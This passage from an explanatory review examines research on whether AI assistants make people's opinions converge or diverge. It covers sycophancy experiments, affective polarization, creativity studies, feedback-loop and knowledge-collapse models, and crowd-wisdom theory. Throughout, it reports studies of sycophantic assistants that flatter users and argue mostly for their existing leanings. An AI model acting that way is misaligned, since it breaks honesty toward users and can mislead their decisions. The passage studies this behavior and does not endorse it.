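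But everyone in these experiments on personal conflicts received an answer from a chatbot or from what they believed was another person, so nobody thought the matter over alone. The results show that a less sycophantic assistant would be better, but not whether people would be better off with no assistant. Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, in which the default assistant made people more confident though few found the rule, also had no group that worked without an assistant. Among these studies of people, only Rathje and colleagues compared a standard assistant with a control group that received no help on the subject, and they found no clear increase in extremity.

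### Ordinary advice on thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison across a much wider range of decisions. In March 2026, they had 1,510 American adults each make ten decisions drawn from a set of thirty. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they sent would double but had a 10% chance of being lost. In others, they decided how much to invest in a fund, how much of a competition winner's prize to give to the loser, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

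Participants first said which way they leaned, then decided alone, after chatting with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with an assistant instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Each person went through all three conditions in random order. The assistants ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and chats lasted about three minutes. Each chat began with a ready-made message that explained the decision and the participant's leaning, which participants could edit.

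The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and was on average agreeable and flattering in each of the 30 tasks. It still brought people with opposing leanings closer together.

| | No chat | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the assistant's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
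| Gap between the two sides' average choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary assistant reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic assistant, most of this convergence disappeared, but the gap was no wider than without a chat.

Few experts expected this result. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 of them, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push the two sides further apart. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged that answer.

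The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in most of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest sign of divergence was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, and it was only marginally significant. Convergence was about equally strong in moral and other decisions, and in tasks with and without a correct answer.

The 0.22 figure is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and if chatting makes some people choose more randomly, the averages of both sides move towards the middle. When the researchers replaced those choices with participants' certainty about which option was better, the overall convergence was about 0.13 standard deviations. Randomness can't explain all of the convergence, because the assistant also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

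### Discounting flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn from an assistant's information and allow for its tendency to agree with them. A simplified version of their model shows how this could work. Ana's opinion starts at 3 and Ben's at 7, so they are 4 apart. Suppose the evidence supports 5, but the assistant shifts its answer one point towards each user, giving Ana 4 and Ben 6. If they know about this shift, both can work out that the unshifted answer is 5. If each then settles halfway between 5 and their original opinion, Ana ends at 4 and Ben at 6, so they are only 2 apart.

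The table compares this case with three others, in which they also settle halfway.

| What the assistant tells Ana and Ben | How they interpret it | Where they end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | They correct for one point of flattery | 4 and 6 | 2 |
| 4 and 6 | They take it at face value | 3.5 and 6.5 | 3 |
| 3 and 7 | They correct for one point of flattery | 3.5 and 6.5 | 3 |
| 1 and 9 | They take it at face value | 2 and 8 | 6 |

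In the third row, the assistant is more sycophantic than Ana and Ben expect, so they don't correct for it enough and converge less. This matches the result for the more sycophantic assistant. Ana and Ben move apart only in the last row, where the assistant gives each of them an answer more extreme than their initial opinion.

The second row shows that people can also converge without discounting the assistant's answers, as long as those answers are closer together than their own opinions. So the experiment's main result doesn't prove that people discounted the flattery. About 38% of the ordinary assistant's arguments opposed the user's leaning, and those might have been enough to make people converge.

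Some other findings support the idea that people discount flattery. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more experience of its flattery, converged more than those who used it less, though they may simply have trusted its information more. Rathje and colleagues' results are evidence against discounting, because their participants tended to see the validating chatbots as unbiased, and people are unlikely to correct for a bias they don't notice.

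The evidence that people learned something is stronger. Convergence was greater when the assistant stated more objective facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. Longer chats did not produce more convergence, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation. But these are correlations, since the researchers did not vary the facts at random.

The averaging example also leaves out confidence. Ana might stay at 3 after an assistant agrees with her, but become much less willing to consider other positions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with the ordinary assistant made people more confident in their decisions. In tasks with a correct answer, at least some of the added confidence was justified, because people also became more accurate. In tasks without one, nobody can check whether it was justified.

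A smaller gap between the two sides' averages also doesn't prove that the population became less varied, because people on the same side may have moved apart.

### Whether assistants will become more sycophantic

If companies made assistants more sycophantic, the convergence could disappear. To check for this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading consumer assistants in September 2026. On average, every model gave more arguments supporting the user's view than opposing it, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant. Models released since 2024 showed no significant trend towards greater sycophancy.

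Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable. Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots, but they compared them with chatbots that challenged people or declined to side with them. People may like some validation without wanting an unlimited amount. If so, companies have a reason to keep their assistants sycophantic but little reason to make them much more so.

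### Feelings about opponents

People can also become less hostile to their opponents without changing their opinions. Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. If Ana and Ben stayed at 3 and 7 but each stopped assuming that the other was foolish or selfish, affective polarization would fall.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of change. In the study, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1, which posed as a supporter of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers compared each combination of party and stance with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed, which they considered most like everyday political talk.

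When a chatbot from the opposing party agreed with participants, affective polarization was about 11% lower, mainly because they felt warmer towards that party. They also thought its members' positions were closer to their own. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed, affective polarization was about 7% lower, but mainly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Participants' own positions on the issue did not change measurably in either case. At least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared.

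The experiment shows that agreement doesn't always divide people, because its effect depends on who seems to be agreeing. But an ordinary assistant doesn't present itself as a Republican or a Democrat, so a user who hears "good point" from it learns nothing about what the other party thinks.

A chatbot that argues for the other side can change opinions as well as feelings. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans argued either for or against their own view on a political issue. Most did so with a chatbot that took the opposite position, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Among people who defended their own view, those who argued with the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who wrote an essay. The chatbot group's feelings towards people on the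 two sides also became more similar, though the difference from the essay writers was not quite statistically significant.

When people argued against their own view, the chatbot was not clearly better than an essay at changing their feelings or opinions. Across both kinds of task, talking to the chatbot did not reduce affective polarization reliably more than writing alone. The chatbot seems to have helped most when it supplied arguments people would not have thought of on their own.

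### Familiar disputes and long memories

People are most likely to converge when they are deciding something new to them and an assistant has information that both sides lack. Few of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants would have arrived with a settled opinion about how much money to send to a stranger who might not receive it. They could learn something new even from an argument for their own side, and they had no loyalty that an argument for the other side would threaten.

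On gun control and abortion, by contrast, most Americans have heard the main arguments, and many see their position as part of who they are. The ordinary chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' experiment had no clear effect, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed in *DeliberationBench*, which suggests that a short chat with an ordinary assistant changes little on such issues. Users are more likely to move apart if the assistant selects facts to suit each of them. It has more room to do this in a dispute over values than on a question with a well-known answer, which may be why ChatGPT rejected claims about vaccines so consistently in Bisbee and colleagues' study.

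Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters tied to identity. Their finding that moral and subjective decisions converged as much as others doesn't rule this out, because a decision can be moral without dividing people into rival groups. Repeating their experiment with questions about gun control, abortion and immigration would be a better test, especially if the researchers also recorded how much each participant's identity depended on the issue.

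All of these conversations were short, whereas many people use the same assistant for months. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can adapt to its user's politics from the first message of a new one, without the user stating a view. In Bisbee and colleagues' tests, the assistants' replies became slightly more similar to the user's statements as conversations went on. Ten more rounds raised the similarity by about 0.016 on a scale where 1 means identical.

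Giving an assistant more personal information about a user may make it warmer without making it give in more easily. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalization made the models more emotionally supportive, but its effect on how independently they judged users' claims depended on their role. An assistant could therefore become friendlier to two users while still giving them much the same information.

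Repeated validation could still have effects that a single chat does not. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a user suggests an idea, the assistant affirms it, and the user returns with more confidence and a bolder version. In the model, even a perfectly rational user can get caught in this spiral. Ana and Ben, in the example, each consulted the assistant only once, so neither could return with a more extreme opinion for it to confirm.

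Long use may also affect how people feel about talking to others. In five experiments with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, sycophantic AI made interacting with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*). If people then spent less time with friends who disagree with them, their thinking could narrow even if the assistant never discussed politics.

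Memory could also weaken the pull towards moderate views that Hvylya reports from the *Financial Times* analysis, because an assistant that knew its users' politics could tilt its replies to match. Researchers could test this by turning memory on for a random half of an assistant's users for several months. If personalization divides people, those who started on opposite sides should end up further apart in the group with memory than in the group without it.

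## Do the effects last, and can they reinforce themselves?

Most of the experiments described so far measured people while they used an assistant or soon after they stopped. The effects could last longer if people keep habits they picked up from an assistant. They could also last if developers train the next assistant on people's altered writing and opinions, which it would then pass on to more people.

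### After the assistant is gone

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, studied 61 college students. On the first day, working alone, they all listed creative uses for an everyday object and suggested improvements to a product. For the next five days, 31 did similar tasks with ChatGPT and 30 did them alone. Everyone worked alone on the seventh day, and a month later they listed uses for a sponge. The students produced 3,302 ideas and 427 product solutions.

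Raters found the ChatGPT group's work more creative while they had the tool, but most of that advantage was gone on the seventh day. The researchers report no difference in creativity a month later either, although one of their tables shows a significant advantage in novelty for the former ChatGPT users (p = 0.038). The similarity between different students' ideas persisted more than the creativity advantage did.

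| Average similarity of uses for an object | Always worked alone | Used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| A month later, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap between the groups was 0.13 while one of them had ChatGPT, 0.03 on the seventh day and 0.06 a month later. If this is right, the students' own ideas had become more alike. That would be much stronger evidence of a change in thinking than similarity between texts written with an assistant's help.

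The evidence is thin, however. Each group had only about 30 students, so the results are less certain than you would expect from the number of ideas. The gap also doubled between the seventh day and the follow-up, whereas a lasting habit would normally fade. Each of those tests used a single object, and the group that always worked alone scored from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the day. A second measure, the area each group's ideas covered on a map of their embeddings, showed no difference on the seventh day.

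In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment that measured the diversity of ideas within and between people. They asked 460 people to list creative uses for three objects, with two minutes for each. One group worked alone. For each object, a second group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, and a third saw seven strategies for finding ideas, based on a standard brainstorming checklist. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without help.

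In this last round, people who had seen strategies came up with ideas that were less original than those of people who had always worked alone, and each of them produced a less varied set. Their ideas also seemed more alike from one person to the next. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ reliably from those who had worked alone.

A strategy may have a more lasting effect than a specific idea because people can reuse it. "Combine it with something else" works for any object, whereas a clever use for a tyre is little help with a bottle. But the strategies also took more effort to read and apply, so that group may have been more tired. The break was also only one minute long, so the experiment can't distinguish a new habit from something still fresh in people's minds.

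In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave 640 people puzzles in which they had to find a word linking three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". When later working alone, people who had received hints from GPT-4o solved about 11 percentage points fewer puzzles than people who had never had help. Those who had received the answers showed no clear loss. The experiment didn't measure diversity, because each puzzle has one correct answer, but it is another case in which guidance left people worse off than direct answers did.

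Whether people think before asking for help may matter more than the kind of help they get. Wong and Qiu (2026), in *Think first, ChatGPT later*, had 196 university students improve a product in one of three ways: alone, using ChatGPT however they liked, or using ChatGPT only after coming up with their own ideas. Everyone then invented a product without help. Students who had used ChatGPT freely did best on the first task but no better than the unaided group on the second. Those who had thought first gained nothing on the first task but did better than both other groups on the second.

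The free users had mostly told ChatGPT to produce solutions, while the think-first group more often worked with it to improve ideas they already had. This suggests that assistants don't have to weaken people's own creativity. But the results are creativity scores, so they don't show whether thinking first also keeps people's ideas different from one another.

### A loop between people and their assistant

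Even if individuals recover quickly, a whole population might not, because each new assistant learns from people whom earlier assistants may have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench a false belief.

In one mathematical model, an assistant and a number of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person receives a new, imperfect measurement in every round. The assistant combines everybody's current beliefs and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. People treat the result as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the assistant. The assistant also treats people's updated beliefs as new evidence, although it helped form them.

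The population settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N is the number of people plus the one assistant, so there are N − 1 people. λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the assistant's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The product on the left shows how much a belief strengthens or weakens on one trip from the people to the assistant and back.

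With 100 people and one assistant, N is 101. If both weights are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. Raising both weights to 0.11 gives 1.21. Old evidence then counts 1.21 times as much after each trip, and nearly 14,000 times as much after 50 trips. New measurements keep arriving, but they are too weak to correct a belief based on evidence that has been counted so often. With weights of 0.09, the product is 0.81, so the repeated evidence fades and people reach the truth.

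Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so even a product with a billion users may not pass this threshold. If the assistant divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the left side of the formula equals λ₂ however many users there are. Lock-in would then require people to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves, a much stronger condition than a weight of 0.1.

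The proof also shows only that the final belief is wrong, not how wrong it is. If 100 people make independent errors in their first measurements, most of those errors cancel out, and the final belief could be close to the truth. The loop is more dangerous when people start with the same error.

### Simulated people and real conversations

To see what might happen with beliefs expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people. Each held an opinion taken from a Reddit debate, for example on whether population decline is good for young people. In every round, the same model also played an "authority" that summarized all the opinions, and the simulated people updated theirs after reading the summary.

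In the simulation, opinions converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, the average began near 0.5 and ended around 0.9. An authority that only averaged opinions would have left it near 0.5, so the language model probably added its own leaning. The simulated people received no new evidence and were told how much to trust the authority. The simulation therefore shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but not that real people would respond the same way.

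The researchers looked for signs of the loop among real users in WildChat. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree where related concepts share a branch. Diversity is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion in users' messages.

WildChat switched to a newer model version three times in the period Qiu and colleagues could test, and each time the trend in diversity turned downwards. Over the whole period, though, diversity on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some users may have learned to use the models for a wider range of purposes. Among the most active 1% of users, new model versions were associated with lower diversity in all six versions of the analysis, but the result was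 statistically significant in only two.

The downward turns are suggestive, but a new version can change people's behaviour without absorbing any of their beliefs. For instance, it might be better at certain tasks, so people use it for them more often. The measure also doesn't record opinions, since people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may mention the same concepts. The study of phrasing habits in the same collection found that users did not grow more alike. A company could test the loop directly by training two versions of an assistant that differ only in whether they learn from recent user data, and giving each to a random half of its users.

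### What could break the loop

People in the lock-in model never talk to one another, but contact between them does not guarantee better beliefs. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start with a population in which everyone repeatedly averages the beliefs of people they know. They then add an AI system whose answer changes according to

next answer = ρ × current answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

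The number ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the AI system updates quickly. People mix the system's answer with what they hear from others. Everybody eventually agrees, with or without the system, so the question is how far their shared belief is from the average of all the original evidence.

Suppose 80 people in one community have evidence that averages 4, and 20 people in another have evidence that averages 9. The average for all 100 is 5. If the larger community writes 90% of the text the system learns from, the system's first answer is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5. People move towards that answer, and a system that updates quickly soon learns from beliefs it has already shifted.

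The researchers prove that when updating is too fast, no range of training weights reliably improves on people talking among themselves. Such a range does exist when updating is slow enough. Giving the smaller community extra weight is not a sure remedy, because the right correction depends on how much the two communities talk to each other, which developers may not know.

Evidence from outside the loop could also prevent lock-in. People can check facts elsewhere, and developers can train assistants on problems whose answers a computer can verify. Qiu and colleagues recognize that such evidence works against lock-in but leave open how strongly. It probably helps more with factual questions than with moral ones.

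A third way out is to stop counting the same evidence twice. Users can hardly do this, because they don't know how much of an answer comes from people who were repeating an assistant. Developers could try to remove AI-written text from the training data, but *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains why this would not be enough. If a writer asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes about them in her own words, a detector will classify her article as human-written, even though ChatGPT chose the films.

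### Two models of knowledge collapse

Rare ideas could disappear even if nobody counts evidence twice. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) attributes this risk to price. People can pay the full cost of learning from the whole range of human knowledge or get a cheaper answer from AI, which favours common views. The Decoder reports an example from the paper in which someone asks what causes inflation and an assistant answers "monetary policy". The answer isn't made up, but it leaves out other explanations.

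In Peterson's simulation, the public's knowledge comes from the 100 most recent pieces of information that people have gathered. Suppose 2% of all knowledge about inflation concerns one unusual explanation. If everyone learns from the full range of knowledge, the latest 100 pieces have a 13% chance of omitting that explanation. If 80% of people use an AI system that never mentions it, the chance rises to 67%. Later learners may then not know to look for it.

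In the simulation, a 20% discount on AI-generated content left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount did. The harm is smaller if people know that unusual perspectives may be valuable and keep looking for them. Convenience discourages this search, though. *Narrowing the Horizon* notes that chatbots and search summaries are becoming easier to use than alternatives such as libraries.

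*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different danger, in which accurate advice removes people's reason to learn. A patient who studies her illness to choose a treatment learns about her own case and also adds a little to what everyone knows about the disease. If an AI system tells her which treatment suits her, she may make a better choice but study less, and she has no reason to consider the knowledge other people lose as a result.

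Shared knowledge also goes out of date. The model describes this as

1 / next period's knowledge = 1 / (current knowledge + new contributions) + change in the world

Knowledge here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's estimates. Suppose knowledge is 4 and changes in the world add 0.1 to the variance each period. People must contribute about 2.67 per period to keep knowledge at 4. If AI advice reduces their contributions to 1, knowledge falls to 3.33 in the next period and eventually levels off at about 2.7.

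That loss would make knowledge vanish only if people put less and less effort into learning as knowledge declined. They may do so in this model, because information about one's own case is useless without general knowledge to interpret it, so people benefit less from learning when they have less shared knowledge to build on.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, or how strongly people's effort responds to a change in the reward for learning. If it is below 4, society's knowledge settles at a stable level above zero as long as it starts with some, though more accurate AI advice lowers that level. If it is above 4, knowledge survives only if society starts with enough of it and the AI's advice is not too accurate. An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about 34%. Better ways of pooling what people learn make collapse less likely.

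Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI tools. This supports the first step of their argument, that private help can reduce public contributions, but not their prediction of collapse. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of their model, objects that nobody has measured the model's elasticity and that the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge is increasingly hard to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues did test a version in which AI produces some general knowledge, and the worst outcome there leaves some knowledge instead of none.

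Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, also objects that everyone in a generation is identical in the model and that generations don't overlap, so no older people are around to pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including them would change the results about when knowledge is stable. The model is best read as a warning about a harm that individual users don't see. It also concerns how much people know, which can fall whether or not their opinions become more alike.

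### Several models instead of one

Using several different AI models may slow this kind of decay. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training on its share, each copy wrote new text. The researchers pooled this text, divided it again and used it to train the copies for the next round. They then tested how well each copy predicted real Wikipedia text.

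A single model did best at first because it had all the real text. Its predictions then deteriorated quickly as it trained on its own output. The group of 16 models started badly but improved, and the group of four had the best average over ten rounds. With a larger model, the best group size after ten rounds rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in every round narrowed the differences but did not remove the advantage of having several models.

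Acemoglu and Lin's study of aggregation reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In their model, several local AI systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improve learning in every environment they considered. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. A mistake in a specialized system is less likely to spread to every topic than a mistake in a global one.

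Experiments like Hodel and West's are a poor guide to human opinion. Their models learned almost entirely from one another's text, while people also learn from their jobs, families and mistakes. A person who reads a bland article can ignore it, but training adjusts a model to whatever text researchers supply. Predicting Wikipedia sentences is also very different from holding a view. The results are more relevant to what future assistants will be able to offer.

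Three competing assistants may provide little more protection than one. The copies in the experiment differed because each had learned from separate text, whereas developers train the leading assistants on much the same web pages.

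## Which loss does more harm to collective knowledge?

Elections, markets and scientific communities combine what many people think, and the result can be better than what any member could produce alone. Homogenization makes people's contributions alike, and narrowing leaves each person with less to contribute. The case that homogenization does more harm starts with what happens when people average their estimates.

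### When errors cancel

Suppose Carla, Dev, Emma and Farid estimate how many delivery vans use the main street on a typical morning. The true number is 50, and they guess 40, 44, 58 and 62. Their average is 51, which is closer than any single guess.

The diversity prediction theorem explains why:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

To prove it, let t be the truth, xᵢ one person's estimate and m the average of all the estimates. Each person's error has two parts:

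xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

When we average this over everyone, the middle term disappears because people's distances from the average, xᵢ − m, add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the squared error of the average, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

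In the example, the squared errors are 100, 36, 64 and 144, which average 86. The variance is 85, and 86 − 85 = 1, which is the squared error of the average estimate, 51.

Suppose all four then consult the same assistant and change their estimates to 46, 47, 47 and 48. Each person is now more accurate. But the average is 47, and its squared error has risen from 1 to 9, because the individual errors are now all in the same direction and no longer cancel.

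Convergence can also help. Suppose the residents estimate how many bicycles use the street. The true number is again 50, and most of their first estimates are much too high.

| Question | Estimates | Average squared error | Variance | Average | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vans, working alone | 40, 44, 58, 62 | 86 | 85 | 51 | 1 |
| Vans, after the assistant | 46, 47, 47, 48 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 47 | 9 |
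| Bicycles, working alone | 48, 52, 66, 70 | 166 | 85 | 59 | 81 |
| Bicycles, after the assistant | 52, 53, 53, 54 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 53 | 9 |

The variance falls by the same amount on both questions, but the group's average gets worse for vans and much better for bicycles. If people adopt a shared answer completely, the group gains whenever that answer is closer to the truth than the group's old average.

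Even a source that is less accurate than the group can help if residents adopt its answer only partly. Suppose the assistant's answer for vans is 46. If all four residents move a fifth of the way towards it, their average falls from 51 to the correct figure of 50, because the group was slightly too high and the assistant was too low. If they rely on the assistant too heavily and move four fifths of the way, the average falls to 47, which is further from the correct figure than their original average.

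The theorem doesn't show that a more varied group is always more accurate. If Carla lowered her estimate by 10 and Farid raised his by 10, the average would still be 51. The variance would rise by 160, but so would the average squared error.

The errors also cancel only if somebody pools the estimates. If each resident uses only their own number, the assistant has helped all of them. The loss falls on the council, which could have asked all four and averaged their answers. An assistant can help each person and still leave the group worse off, as with Doshi and Hauser's stories.

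### Many people and many thoughts

One person can also make several estimates and average them. As a simple illustration, suppose that n people each make k estimates, and that the error in each estimate has three parts. One is an error that everybody shares, another is a personal error that affects all of one person's estimates, and the last is noise that changes from one estimate to the next. If the personal errors and the noise are independent and have no overall tendency to be too high or too low, then

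expected squared error = shared error² + between-person variance / n + within-person variance / (nk)

The table assumes a shared error of 3, a between-person variance of 80 and a within-person variance of 40.

| People | Estimates each | Expected squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 129 |
| 1 | 10 | 93 |
| 2 | 1 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.08 |

Averaging one estimate from each of two people gives a more accurate answer than averaging ten estimates from one person. Averaging across 1,000 people leaves almost no error except what they share, so it hardly matters whether each person makes one estimate or ten.

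In this formula, lower variance between people is an advantage if nothing else changes. Homogenization does harm by replacing personal errors, which cancel out across the group, with a shared error that remains. Narrower individual thinking does almost no harm in a large group, because other people supply the variety each person lacks.

Evidence from before conversational assistants existed is consistent with this. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses from contests at a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many small objects filled a giant champagne glass, and many guessed more than once. On a logarithmic scale, and with the effect of learning removed, the variance between people was about twice the variance within them, as in the example above. Averaging any number of guesses from one person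 was only slightly more accurate than averaging single guesses from two people.

The contests also show that a large crowd can share an error. In 2015, the glass held 22,186 casino chips. There were more than 400,000 guesses, and their geometric mean, an average that suits numbers of very different sizes, was 41,278. That is 86% too high, and more guesses of the same kind wouldn't have corrected it.

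### Seeing other people's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people learn one another's estimates. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities recorded in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between attempts they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for accurate answers, so they had no reason to agree just to fit in.

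When participants saw other people's estimates, their own converged, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so a bracket around the middle estimates had to include about one more on each side to contain it. Meanwhile, participants became more confident.

The study's title suggests a bigger loss than the study found. If anything, the error of the group's average answer fell slightly. Since the variance of the answers fell without raising that error, the diversity prediction theorem implies that individuals became more accurate on average. The groups did lose a useful warning, because a wide spread of answers gives a decision-maker reason to be careful.

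Other researchers question the general claim that social influence doesn't make groups more accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which feedback about others' estimates or arguments improved a group's accuracy. Whether social influence helps probably depends a good deal on the questions and the starting estimates.

The Zurich students could share only what the group already knew, whereas an assistant brings in information from outside. An assistant could therefore improve a group's average much more than the students' feedback did, or pull it much further from the truth.

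### Rival theories

Scientists need somebody to find the right theory and don't usually average the ones they have, so they have a different reason to value differences between people.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that an individual is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they still have not found the structure.

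In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds when n people use it is

p(1 − e^(−rn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and r measures how quickly extra workers help. Suppose p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model building, r is 0.1 for both, and there are 20 chemists. If all of them use X-rays, the chance of success is about 52%. If 13 use X-rays and 7 build models, the chances are about 44% for X-rays and 15% for model building. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so the overall chance of success is the sum, about 59%.

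Suppose every chemist asks the same assistant which method is more promising. It correctly says X-rays, and they all follow its advice. The community is now worse off than if some of them had ignored it. Convergence in research can therefore do harm even when the shared answer is right, whereas in the estimation example it did harm only when the answer was wrong.

This argument is about what people work on, which need not match what they believe. All 20 chemists could believe that X-rays are the better method, as long as seven of them build models anyway. Grants and prizes might encourage this. But Kitcher notes that a scientist who wants to find the truth for herself seems to have reason to pursue the theory she thinks is true. Stubborn people can then be useful. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably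 Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and it turned out to be right.

The best division of labour is hard to calculate in practice. Michael Weisberg's research page *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that small changes to two key assumptions make models like Kitcher's behave quite differently.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a related danger by simulating scientists who chose between two methods. Each scientist tried whichever method looked better so far and learned from the results of their contacts. Groups were less likely to settle on the better method when everyone saw every result than when each scientist saw the results of only two others. A few unlucky early results could turn a well-connected group away from the better method, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. An assistant that summarizes the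 latest findings for everyone might have a similar effect.

Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the human stomach, which, on the usual account, persuaded researchers to drop the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that bacteria are the main cause. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. They also argue that other historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find, so the mechanism is possible but has little historical support so far.

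A scientific community also needs to agree eventually. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that anything that keeps scientists' views diverse can delay agreement on a good theory. In Zollman's simulations, limited communication and strong initial beliefs each helped on their own, but groups with both often failed to agree at all. Research therefore benefits from diverse views while the answer is uncertain and from agreement once the evidence is clear.

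An assistant could support the early stage by not recommending the current favourite to everyone. In simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one available.

### Does diversity beat ability?

A well-known theorem seems to make an even stronger case for differences between people. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page describe each problem solver as a rule that takes any proposed solution and returns one at least as good. They assume that

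- every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution
- whenever a solution isn't the best, at least one solver in the pool can change it
- one solver is better on average than all the others
- applying the same solver twice achieves no more than applying it once.

Hong and Page conclude that, under these conditions, there is a group size at which randomly drawn solvers will outperform the same number of the best solvers from a larger random sample.

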